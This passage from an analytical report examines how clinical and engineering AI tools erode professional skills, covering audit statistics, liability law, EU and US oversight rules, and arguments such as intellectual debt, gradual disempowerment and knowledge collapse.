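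If a hospital withholds a tool with a proven and substantial benefit so that staff keep their skills, and cannot restore it before any harm is done, patients should at least be told and be free to refuse. If most of them refuse, that is some evidence that the trade was unfair.

### Limiting what the tool may do

A hospital can also reduce the number of errors its staff need to catch by using the tool only within its limits of validity. The developer states the conditions of use, and the software warns or gives no plan when a case falls outside them. Warnings still miss many errors. In the clinic described earlier, the tool gives 3.9 wrong plans per 100 patients, 2 of them in cases outside its limits. If warnings catch four-fifths of the cases outside the limits, they cover only 1.6 of the wrong plans. The other 2.3 arrive without a warning, and a physician used to warnings may take the lack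 of one as a sign that the plan is correct.

When a tool sometimes declines to give a plan, some people may accept more of the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that people who regard themselves as experts find it tiring to decide repeatedly whether to trust a tool, and that abstention may spare them some of these decisions. The paper does not predict the same effect for people who doubt their own expertise. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the tool declines in the right cases.

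In a staged release, people supervise a tool closely at first and less as it builds up a record. Suppose an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterward, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

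If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, that limit falls to 0.6%. These limits are low enough to be useful for acne creams but would be alarmingly high for anticoagulants. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

The weekly sample has to catch errors that appear later, for instance after an update. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 1%. They have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week, so they will wait about five and a half weeks on average for the first one. This calculation assumes that they recognise every error they see, which no experiment with physicians would support. Detection takes longer if the reviewing physician has begun to approve prescriptions by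 habit after seeing hundreds of correct ones.

The design is still good, mainly because the task is narrow. Reviewers can write down what a correct acne prescription looks like, and most mistakes will do little harm. Reaching a 500th patient would mean less for a general chatbot, since the next question may be about a different disease.

### Auditing unassisted performance

None of these methods can be judged a success unless someone measures how well people work without the tool. The number of cases this takes is larger than most managers would guess. To compare two detection rates, p₁ before and p₂ after, a clinic needs about

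n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

procedures in each period. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036 ≈ 820

An endoscopist who does 200 unaided colonoscopies a year would need more than four years to complete each period. The 19 Polish doctors did about 42 each in the three months before the software was introduced. With 42 procedures before and 42 after, a doctor's detection rate would have to fall from 28.4% to about 6% for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A doctor can therefore lose a fifth of her detection rate without her or anyone else being able to tell.

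Pooling the doctors' results provides enough data, but a clinic's average can stay level while some of its doctors improve and others get worse. Testing each doctor separately produces false alarms, because in a group of 20 whose skill has not changed, about one will show a significant change by chance at each audit.

Cases with known answers make an audit much more efficient. The detection rate is an imprecise measure because it doesn't distinguish a colonoscopy with no adenoma from one in which the doctor missed it. If 40% of patients have an adenoma, the fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% means that the doctor finds 56% of the patients who have one, down from 71%. Suppose she instead watched videos known to contain an adenoma, mixed with others so that she couldn't assume every video had one. The same formula then gives about 160 videos with an adenoma in each period. This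 would test only whether she recognizes adenomas, not how well she steers the camera.

A hospital can test the checking of plans in a similar way, by mixing plans known to be wrong in with real ones and withdrawing any that a physician approves. Airport security services do this when they project images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage. If a physician caught 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated h would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The planted errors would also keep her in the habit of finding errors. But the hospital would need a completely reliable way to stop the planted plans before they reached a patient, and staff might resent the deception.

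When physicians record their own judgment before seeing the machine's plan, their first answers provide daily audit data with little extra work. These answers may understate what physicians can do, since someone who knows help is coming may answer hastily. Physicians may also be reluctant to create a record of every time they changed a right answer to a wrong one, particularly if a lawyer could obtain it.

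### What hospitals were doing in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, hospital leaders were openly discussing skill loss. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are putting safeguards in place to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Prioritising trainees is reasonable because they have no earlier skill to fall back on.

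Duke University (2026) describes a programme at Duke Health that evaluates AI tools and continues to monitor them in use. Such monitoring can find a model that has drifted beyond its limits of validity, but finding out whether clinicians could still work without the model requires a separate assessment. At a conference that Tanner covered, Duke's chief health information officer, Eric Poon, said, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," and asked which skills clinicians need to retain.

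Hospitals keep backup generators for power cuts, and HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, argues that every hospital should also have a plan for operating without AI. Such a plan needs staff who can write treatment plans without the software, as well as paper forms. A hospital could test its staff by switching off the software for a morning and scoring the treatment plans they write for simulated patients, much as engineers test a generator by cutting the mains supply.

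## Who answers for a plan the machine made

In medicine and engineering, whoever signs a machine-generated plan is usually legally responsible for it, much as if she had made it herself. This gives an injured patient someone to hold to account and gives the professional a reason to check the plan. But her signature doesn't guarantee that she checked it, or that she could have found an error if she had. A hospital can have a physician's name on every order without ever having tested its staff with the software off.

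### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts her seal on drawings and calculations before anyone builds from them. She may seal only work done under her responsible charge, which licensing laws typically define as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering. She can leave calculations to other people or to software, but she has to direct the work and verify the result. Sealing work that she neither directed nor checked is called plan stamping, and an engineer can lose her licence for it.

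The profession's main bodies hold that AI changes none of this. NCSEA, the structural engineers' council, tells engineers to validate all outputs, "whether generated by AI, interns, or software tools", and compares an AI's error to a mistake by an intern or junior engineer. It also expects lawsuits over unsafe designs made with AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in its policy on AI and engineering responsibility that AI cannot be held accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The insurers, lawyers and licensing officials whom the ACEC Research Institute interviewed agreed that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver.

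The comparison with an intern settles who is to blame, but it makes supervision sound easier than it is. A supervisor knows roughly what interns get wrong, because she used to be one. She can ask an intern why he assumed a brace at the middle of a column, and he will probably remember the answer next time. With a language model, she may not know which mistakes to expect, and its explanation may be as wrong as the design.

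### Two identical designs

In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) imagines two engineers who each use machine learning to design the steel connections of a mid-rise building. The two cases differ only in their paperwork, since the connections are identical and equally safe.

The first engineer uses the software for preliminary sizing. Her file contains hand calculations for the forces that simple formulas can give, and upper and lower bounds for the rest. She records the model's limits of validity, such as the steel grades and frame types it covers. Where the training data are thin, she adds safety factors and explains them. Any competent engineer could rebuild the design from her file without the software.

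The second engineer types the building's geometry and loads into a vendor's website and copies the resulting connections onto his drawings. His file holds screenshots, a few spot checks, the vendor's claim of 95% reliability, and a contract in which the vendor disclaims most liability.

Naser argues that if something goes wrong, a court would apply the ordinary negligence standard to the first engineer and ask whether she did what a competent engineer would have done. The second engineer might be accused of plan stamping. A claimant could also argue that the design was a defective product, for which the law can impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. These are thought experiments about how a lawyer might argue, not accounts of how courts have ruled.

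The second engineer's spot checks would usually find nothing. If 95% reliability means that one connection in 20 is wrong, five connections picked at random will all be right about 77% of the time. He would then seal a set of drawings with many bad connections in it.

Naser's test requires more than a signature, because somebody has to do the hand calculations. But it checks only the file, and a firm could have a language model write the calculations and the reasons for each override. A reproducible analysis can also be wrong: another engineer could have repeated Hartford's and got the same answer, because the mistake was assuming that the braces worked. When an assumption is written down, a reviewer can at least compare it with the drawings.

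Records also matter to people who arrive later. In another of Naser's scenarios, software monitors a building's floors, and staff must call the engineer if a risk index passes 0.65. She later raises the limit to 0.70 for brief spikes, but a special condition, such as heavy equipment, requires a call even below that. In one version she revises the formal protocol. In the other she sends an email that mentions only the new number, so nobody calls when a conference brings in heavy displays and the index reaches 0.68. The engineer understood the limits in both versions, but in the second the staff did not know when the new number applied.

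### Blamed for following, blamed for rejecting

Sánchez explains that a physician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. Malpractice law usually compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, but there is no settled custom for using AI yet.

A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence, so the bind is less severe than it sounds. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that, according to a legal statement published in July, *Bolam* still applies when clinicians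 use AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects courts to ask whether relying on the AI, or rejecting it, was a logical decision that responsible doctors would support.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that physicians are not automatically negligent when they decline to defer to a machine that is better than most doctors. The machine's reliability in real clinics is often uncertain and, more fundamentally, negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances.

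The error rates support this view. In the clinic described earlier, the tool was wrong in 3.9% of cases overall but in 40% of those outside its limits of validity. If the physician had noticed the patient's wasted muscles, which put him outside those limits, the relevant accuracy was 60%, not the 96% a lawyer could cite against her in court. She also had a specific reason to think this plan was wrong. A physician who rejects plans without such a reason has a much weaker defence.

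Mills & Reeve also suggests that courts may expect physicians to second-guess the tools less as evidence of the tools' competence builds up. That would be fair to physicians, who cannot redo every calculation. It would also remove one of the remaining pressures on them to stay able to do the calculations themselves.

### The first English claims

Sánchez cites a September 2026 *BMJ* article in which Daniel Sokol, a barrister and medical ethicist, reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims identifying AI use in a patient's care as a possible factor. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England. The AI-related claims are allegations, and no court has yet used one to set out what standard of care applies.

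Complaints to regulators are also few. HSJ (2026), a journal for health service managers, found that the General Medical Council had received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two. This low total for a whole country's doctors is poor evidence that their plans are safe, because after a silent failure the doctor and the patient may both be unaware that there is anything to complain about.

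The Medical Protection Society, which has an interest in the matter because it defends doctors against claims, warned in June that clinicians could end up taking all the blame for defective software. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* attributes this risk to British product liability law, which does not clearly define AI systems as products. A patient who cannot easily sue the developer will sue whoever treated her. The Guardian (2026) reports one of the society's examples, in which an AI wrongly recommends more of the anticoagulant warfarin and the patient bleeds so severely that she needs surgery and intensive care.

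In NHS care, though, the person blamed usually does not pay the compensation. NHS Resolution says in its AI guidance that its schemes cover negligence claims even when staff used AI in ways their employer had not approved. It thinks patients are far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the AI's developer. Clyde & Co adds that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust cannot escape responsibility by handing part of a patient's care to somebody else. A doctor can still lose her registration and reputation, but the trust bears the financial risk, and it also decides which tools to buy and how many patients she sees.

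Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on some ground other than that the system produced it, and to record that justification. In the case of the woman with the blood clot, this would require more than a signature. The physician would have to write a reason such as "Her kidneys are normal for her build" rather than "The tool advised the standard dose," and she would have to look at the patient's build before writing it. If she let the software write her notes too, she could skip that check.

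In law, a court has already examined how signed work was produced. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the English High Court publicly admonished a law firm, a partner and a senior associate over two letters to the court that contained false and misleading information. According to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*, a junior solicitor had used an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The judge found that the solicitor had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process", and the law firm Shakespeare Martineau notes that he also criticised those who reviewed the work. A court can check whether a statement in a letter is false, but it is much harder to establish, two years later, how carefully a physician thought about a dose.

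### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

European legislators have tried to specify what a reviewer needs. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most medical devices with AI in them. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

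Hospitals and firms that use such systems have their own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Regulators could read "competence" as skill in operating the software or as the ability to judge a treatment plan without it. Only the second would protect a patient from a dose that looks plausible but is wrong.

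The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Sánchez, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

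The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to assess compliance. It also softens a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on developers, because automation bias also depends on the context in which people work. It adds that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. A developer could satisfy the duty's wording with an on-screen warning that barely changes what users do.

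Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work. There is no equivalent rule for treatment plans. Having a second physician check every prescription would be expensive, but the biometric rule shows that legislators can require an actual check when they think an error would be serious enough.

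### The American test of independent review

US law addresses the same problem by specifying which software needs government scrutiny. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet these conditions can still be sold, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a device.

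The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency asks developers to describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the underlying logic and data, and the validation results. It also asks them to point out missing or unusual information about the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions generally falls outside the exemption because the clinician has too little time to review its recommendations.

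The revision also loosened one restriction. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. The FDA presumably preferred lists because it thought choosing from one makes a physician think, but in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, lists made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

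The exemption depends on what the software makes possible, not on what the physician does. A dosing tool that displayed its inputs, the kidney formula and the relevant guideline might well qualify. A physician who knows how creatinine works could see from this information that muscle mass was missing, but one who had always let software choose the dose would find nothing wrong with it.

The American and European rules also depend heavily on what a developer says its product is for. A general chatbot does not ordinarily become a medical device when a physician asks it for a dose, so physicians may have the least regulatory protection when they use the tools whose limits are hardest to know.

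### Whether liability supplies time and skill

All these duties assume that the person who signs has the time, information and skill to review the plan. Checking 40 plans a day at five minutes each takes a physician three hours and twenty minutes. If her employer bought the software so that she could see more patients, she won't have that time. Sánchez observes that countersigning a recommendation without examining it can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop". A physician who does this takes on the blame for the plan without making the patient safer.

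The best reply is that liability gives employers a reason to supply what the reviewer lacks. NHS Resolution, for example, advises NHS organisations to train staff in each tool's limitations, monitor the tool for drift, record which version was in use, and make sure clinicians can interpret its recommendations. It also advises them to require developers to carry adequate indemnity cover, which would pass some of the cost to the people who know the software best. A trust that ignores this advice will find a claim harder to defend.

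How strong this incentive is depends on how often harmed patients are compensated. Suppose a proper check costs $30 of a physician's time, the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, and she corrects 60% of its errors. One wrong plan in ten would cause harm worth $200,000. Ignoring any right plans she spoils, each check then prevents

0.01 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $120

of harm on average, so it is well worth doing. But if only one harmed patient in five receives compensation, the hospital saves just $24 by paying for the check and is better off without it. At least one in four would have to be compensated before the check paid for itself, and silent failures are the errors least likely to lead to a claim.

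Skill loss weakens the incentive further. If the physician's chance of correcting an error falls from 60% to 30%, each check saves the hospital only $12. The hospital could restore her skill, but that takes years of practice, while skipping practice saves money this year. A hospital that trains its residents badly may never pay for their mistakes, because most of them will make those mistakes elsewhere.

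The incentive also depends on what courts accept as a check. If clicking "reviewed" is a good defence, hospitals will require only the click, which costs them almost nothing. If courts instead require the physician's reasons, as Sokol recommends, or a calculation that another engineer could repeat, as Naser recommends, employers have to pay for people who can provide them.

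## Does society need people who understand what the machines do?

Courts can make employers pay for people who understand machine-generated plans, but only while such people exist. Some writers argue that society should make sure they continue to exist, even where no hospital or firm would find it worth the money.

1. Capable systems still fail outside their limits of validity, and nobody fully knows where those limits are.
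2. Noticing such a failure and recovering from it takes understanding that does not depend on the system that failed.
3. People lose that understanding if they do not use it, and rebuilding it is slow.
4. As systems become more capable, people delegate more to them and have more to lose when they fail.
5. Society should therefore deliberately preserve the understanding.

The first four are claims of fact, though the second depends partly on how its terms are defined. The fifth is a judgement about what is worth paying for.

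### How well the argument holds up

There is strong evidence that the capable systems researchers have tested still fail, and nobody can list the limits of a general-purpose chatbot. It is uncertain whether this will still be true in ten years. Developers may make failures very rare, but a long run of correct plans is weak evidence about kinds of cases that have not yet come up.

A check that shares a system's blind spot will miss the same errors, so some independence is necessary by definition. It is less obvious that the check must be a person who understands the task. Measuring the sag in Hartford's roof required no theory of structures, but concluding from the sag that the design was wrong did. Another machine might have drawn that conclusion, so the claim that such a person is needed is the most disputable of the factual claims.

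The evidence on skill loss is mixed. The accountants forgot whole tasks, but nobody has reproduced the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists. Lost skills are slow to rebuild mainly when few experts are left to teach them.

Delegation is growing, but the total harm from failures may grow or shrink. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases a year and gets 5% of them wrong, making 50 errors. A later version handles 100,000 cases a year and gets 0.1% wrong. It is fifty times as reliable but makes 100 errors. At an error rate of 0.02%, it would make only 20. People working without the tool might have made thousands of errors in those 100,000 cases, so even 100 could be a great improvement. But each error could do more harm if nobody is left who can correct it.

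Even if all four factual claims are true, the conclusion depends on two more. The harm prevented by preserving the understanding must outweigh the expense, and the understanding must be unlikely to survive without deliberate effort. There is good reason to expect that it won't survive, since a clinic that keeps its staff in practice bears the whole expense and gets only part of the benefit. AI researchers have also done little work on the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences, including about 18,000 from 2025, and found none on deskilling. Nobody has measured whether preserving the understanding would be worth the expense.

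### Intellectual debt

*Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) describes what people give up when they have answers without reasons. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, starts with drug discovery, where researchers often learn that a substance works long before anyone knows why. Aspirin dates from 1897, but researchers did not explain how it works until 1995. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown, according to its leaflet. Society takes on intellectual debt when it uses such an answer and puts off explaining it. In Zittrain's view, machine learning spreads this practice from drugs to a seemingly unlimited number of fields.

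An explanation is useful partly because it helps people predict where an answer will stop working. Anyone who knows that muscles release creatinine can predict, before any patient is harmed, that a formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine will fail in a patient with wasted muscles. Knowing only that the formula has worked in 10,000 patients isn't enough to predict this.

Zittrain also worries about systems that interact. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered the same unremarkable used book about flies, with the cheaper copy priced at more than $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other seller's software set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059), so a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Each rule was sensible by itself, but nobody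 was watching both. Zittrain's third worry is that research may shift away from finding explanations, because companies are often satisfied with answers alone.

He proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the most dangerous ones. Companies whose systems the public depends on might have to deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them.

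The comparison with drugs also weakens the case for understanding everything. People took aspirin for 98 years without knowing how it worked, and were right to do so. Zittrain himself thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation. His argument therefore supports seeking particular explanations where the stakes are high. It also concerns things that nobody knows, whereas the physician treating the woman with the blood clot lacks a fact that any kidney specialist could tell her. Training can fix that without new research.

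### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that is more about power than error. It argues that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

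If AI replaces the human work that institutions depend on, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people are less able to press their demands. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively. Losses of human influence in one area can spread to others, for instance when a company uses its economic power to shape the laws that govern it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if no AI ever seizes control.

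Skills may be lost through "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and governments stop training people for work before AI can do it, because they expect AI to take it over. Tanner gives the example of radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that AI would soon displace radiologists, but Theo Zanos, who heads health AI at the hospital group Northwell Health, says the shortage of radiologists is now worse than ever. If hospitals had closed their training programmes because of Hinton's prediction, the shortage would be even worse.

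As AI does more, people may need AI to review what it has done. For example, a legislator who cannot follow a 4,000-page regulation drafted by AI may ask another AI system to summarise it.

Preserving skills would answer only part of this argument. A physician who can set every dose by hand has little influence if no hospital needs her to. She would also need authority, such as a vote on which tools the hospital buys. The forecast is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If the loss of human competence damaged the factories, power grids and companies that AI depends on, its progress might slow before people lost much control.

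### How knowledge could collapse in an economic model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models one version of the argument mathematically. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how the kidneys clear a drug, from knowledge of a particular case, such as how well one patient's kidneys work. A decision requires both. When a physician works out a hard case, she learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. She is rewarded almost entirely for helping the patient, so she has little reason to consider how much the added knowledge helps everyone else.

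An AI tool that supplies the case-specific answer reduces her reason to make the effort. In the basic model the tool adds nothing to general knowledge, so the profession's stock of it receives less each year. The stock also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments appear. With simpler symbols than the paper's, the rule is

1/X_next = 1/(X + kE) + s

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the true state of things, so 1/X is the community's uncertainty. E is everyone's total effort, k is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and s is the uncertainty that a changing world adds each period.

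Suppose s is 0.1 and X is 5. If effort adds 5 units, then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, and X stays at 5. If people start using AI and their effort adds only 2 units, X begins to fall. If effort stays at that level, X settles at about 3.6, which means the community knows less than before but its knowledge has not collapsed.

General knowledge, X, collapses only if the effort people put into learning keeps falling. General knowledge makes case-specific learning more useful, so as X shrinks, people gain less from learning and do less of it. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is roughly proportional to X², so a community with half the knowledge needs only a quarter of the effort to maintain it. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so halving X cuts the reward by about 29%.

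Whether knowledge recovers depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, the 29% cut in reward halves their effort, which is still above the quarter they need, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. AI reduces general knowledge but does not trap a community at zero if the elasticity is below 4. If it is above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and once AI is accurate enough, every community does.

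By the same reasoning, Acemoglu and colleagues find that beyond some point a more accurate tool makes people worse off in the long run. They find that the best policy can be to suspend the tool until knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy by adding random noise to its advice.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity, so nobody knows which side of the line any profession is on. Medicine and engineering are probably on the safer side. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. On this model, compulsory residency protects the whole profession's knowledge as well as the resident's own patients.

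The best evidence for the mechanism comes from programming. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may be working out the same problems in private chats and company documents. If so, the knowledge has moved out of public view. People may also put the effort they save into harder problems and publish what they learn, a possibility the basic model leaves out.

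The model's assumptions about people are also simple. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical people in generations that never overlap, and argues that including an older generation would change its main results on stability. The model's assumptions about AI are already doubtful in some fields. In an extension of the model, an AI that discovers general knowledge keeps the stock of that knowledge from reaching zero. The model also assumes that a person must combine the tool's advice with her own general knowledge. If the tool can reliably combine the two on its own, its advice does not become useless when people forget the science behind it.

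In a second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare one global system that gathers everyone's knowledge with several local or specialised ones. They find that replacing the local systems with the global one makes people learn less well about at least one thing. This is another reason for concern about shared dependence, separate from the risk that every user fails at once.

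### Three different goals

These writers all want people to understand what machines do, but for different reasons. Zittrain mostly wants them to catch errors. The engineers who rebuilt Sleipner with slide-rule methods needed to manage without their tool. Kulveit and colleagues want people to remain able to decide what the tools are for. A hospital could achieve any one of these goals and fail at the others.

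Catching errors requires someone who can recognise a bad plan before it does harm. That person does not need to produce a good plan as quickly as the machine, or by the same method. For example, a one-line check would have exposed the error in Sleipner's shear forces, although it would not have been enough to design the platform.

To survive the loss of a tool, a sector needs enough people who can do the work themselves. They don't need to know how the tool works. The tool's accuracy doesn't affect how many of them the sector needs on the day the tool stops working. Backup software from another supplier can meet part of the need if it doesn't fail at the same time.

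Deciding what a tool is for takes less technical skill and more authority. The mistake with the health-cost algorithm was to use predicted cost to choose which patients got extra help. A nurse who could not have built or repaired the algorithm could still have objected to that choice, if someone had explained it to her and given her a say. A vote on the hospital's purchasing committee can help staff influence such choices, and practising dose calculations by hand can help them treat patients during an outage, but neither can replace the other.

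Improving the tool also affects each goal differently. A better tool makes fewer errors to catch, but losing it does more damage because people rely on it for more. Even if it never makes a mistake, someone still has to decide what it should aim at. Most objections to the argument are strong against one of these goals and weak against another.

### Calculators, writing and surgery

People have often been wrong to worry about earlier tools. Plato condemned writing for letting people rely on marks outside themselves, but few people would now give up literacy. In the classroom studies described earlier, calculators improved pupils' ability to carry out operations and solve problems. Margondai and colleagues add a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Part of that difference may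 arise because people whose memory is failing give up their computers. Still, there is little sign that ordinary tools make people less capable in general.

A calculator leaves its user to decide what to calculate, and it is so rarely wrong that she hardly needs to be able to catch its errors. Language models are not yet that reliable, so their users still need this ability. Kulveit and colleagues add that people displaced by earlier tools could move to other kinds of thinking, but AI may come to compete with them at nearly all kinds.

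Surgery is a harder case for the argument because the profession did lose a skill. Nabil Chehade had feared that his younger colleagues could not do the open operation, but by his account they turned out not to need it. This is one surgeon's recollection rather than a study of outcomes, and he says only that many complications no longer need the old operation. His fear may also have been justified before the new techniques improved.

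Still, his example suggests that a profession can safely let a skill go once the new technology can be used to fix its own failures. Surgeons eventually learned to treat many complications of keyhole surgery with keyhole techniques. But a dosing tool that cannot detect when a patient is missing muscle cannot correct the resulting error, so somebody still has to know what creatinine measures. Society needs to preserve only the old techniques that would rescue people when the new ones fail.

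### Leaving the checking to other machines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than three years. The community around the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks, according to the community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

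No one person could have read the whole proof by then, and nobody needed to. A proof in Lean is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A short core program checks every step, and a false step fails whether a person, an AI or a random process found the chain. People have to trust the core program, confirm that the proof adds no assumptions, and read the final statement to make sure it is the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is only a few lines long and rests on definitions that many mathematicians know well.

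This is a counterexample to the claim that only human understanding can provide an independent check. It also shows that mathematicians could be certain of the result at once without knowing why it is true, which is intellectual debt without the usual risk of error. They may be able to work out the explanation later. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes computer checks that confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. At the same pace, someone could read that in under a week, though understanding it would take much longer.

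Engineers and physicians can also use automatic checks for part of their work. The error at Sleipner was a miscalculation in which the computed forces did not balance the water pressure. A program could have checked that balance and rejected the analysis without anyone understanding the mesh.

At Hartford, by contrast, a computer might have correctly proved that the roof in the engineers' model could carry the snow. The real roof would still have fallen, because its braces did not work as the engineers had assumed. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to check whether those assumptions hold in the real world.

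The same gap exists in the treatment of the woman with the blood clot. Suppose a guideline allows the standard dose when the kidneys filter more than 50 ml of blood a minute. The formula estimates 85, but her true figure is 35. A program could verify, with every step correct, that the plan follows the guideline for a patient with an estimate of 85, and she might still bleed. Someone would have to correct the requirement to use the true figure instead of the estimate, but no computer can prove that figure from her age, sex and creatinine.

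Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar distinction. AI can generate new knowledge in formal proof and in games because a program can test each result immediately. When checking is slow or expensive, AI is more likely to draw on its own earlier output.

Machines might also be able to compare a plan with the world. A camera could detect thin arms, and software could order a different blood test. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that machine oversight may sometimes be appropriate, but argue that people can respond to situations in ways that nobody can write down as rules. They reason that if anyone could, programmers would probably have put those rules into the system already. This argument is weaker than it looks, because language models have learned from examples many things that no programmer wrote down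 as rules.

A better reply is that no program can check whether a plan fits the world the way Lean's core program checks a proof. The only final test is what happens to the patient or the building, which may take years to learn. A second model can review the plan, but it may share the first one's errors. Machines can take over more of this work as they build a record of doing it well. Until then, someone who understands the task has to judge whether that record is good enough and covers the case at hand.

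### When keeping people involved costs lives

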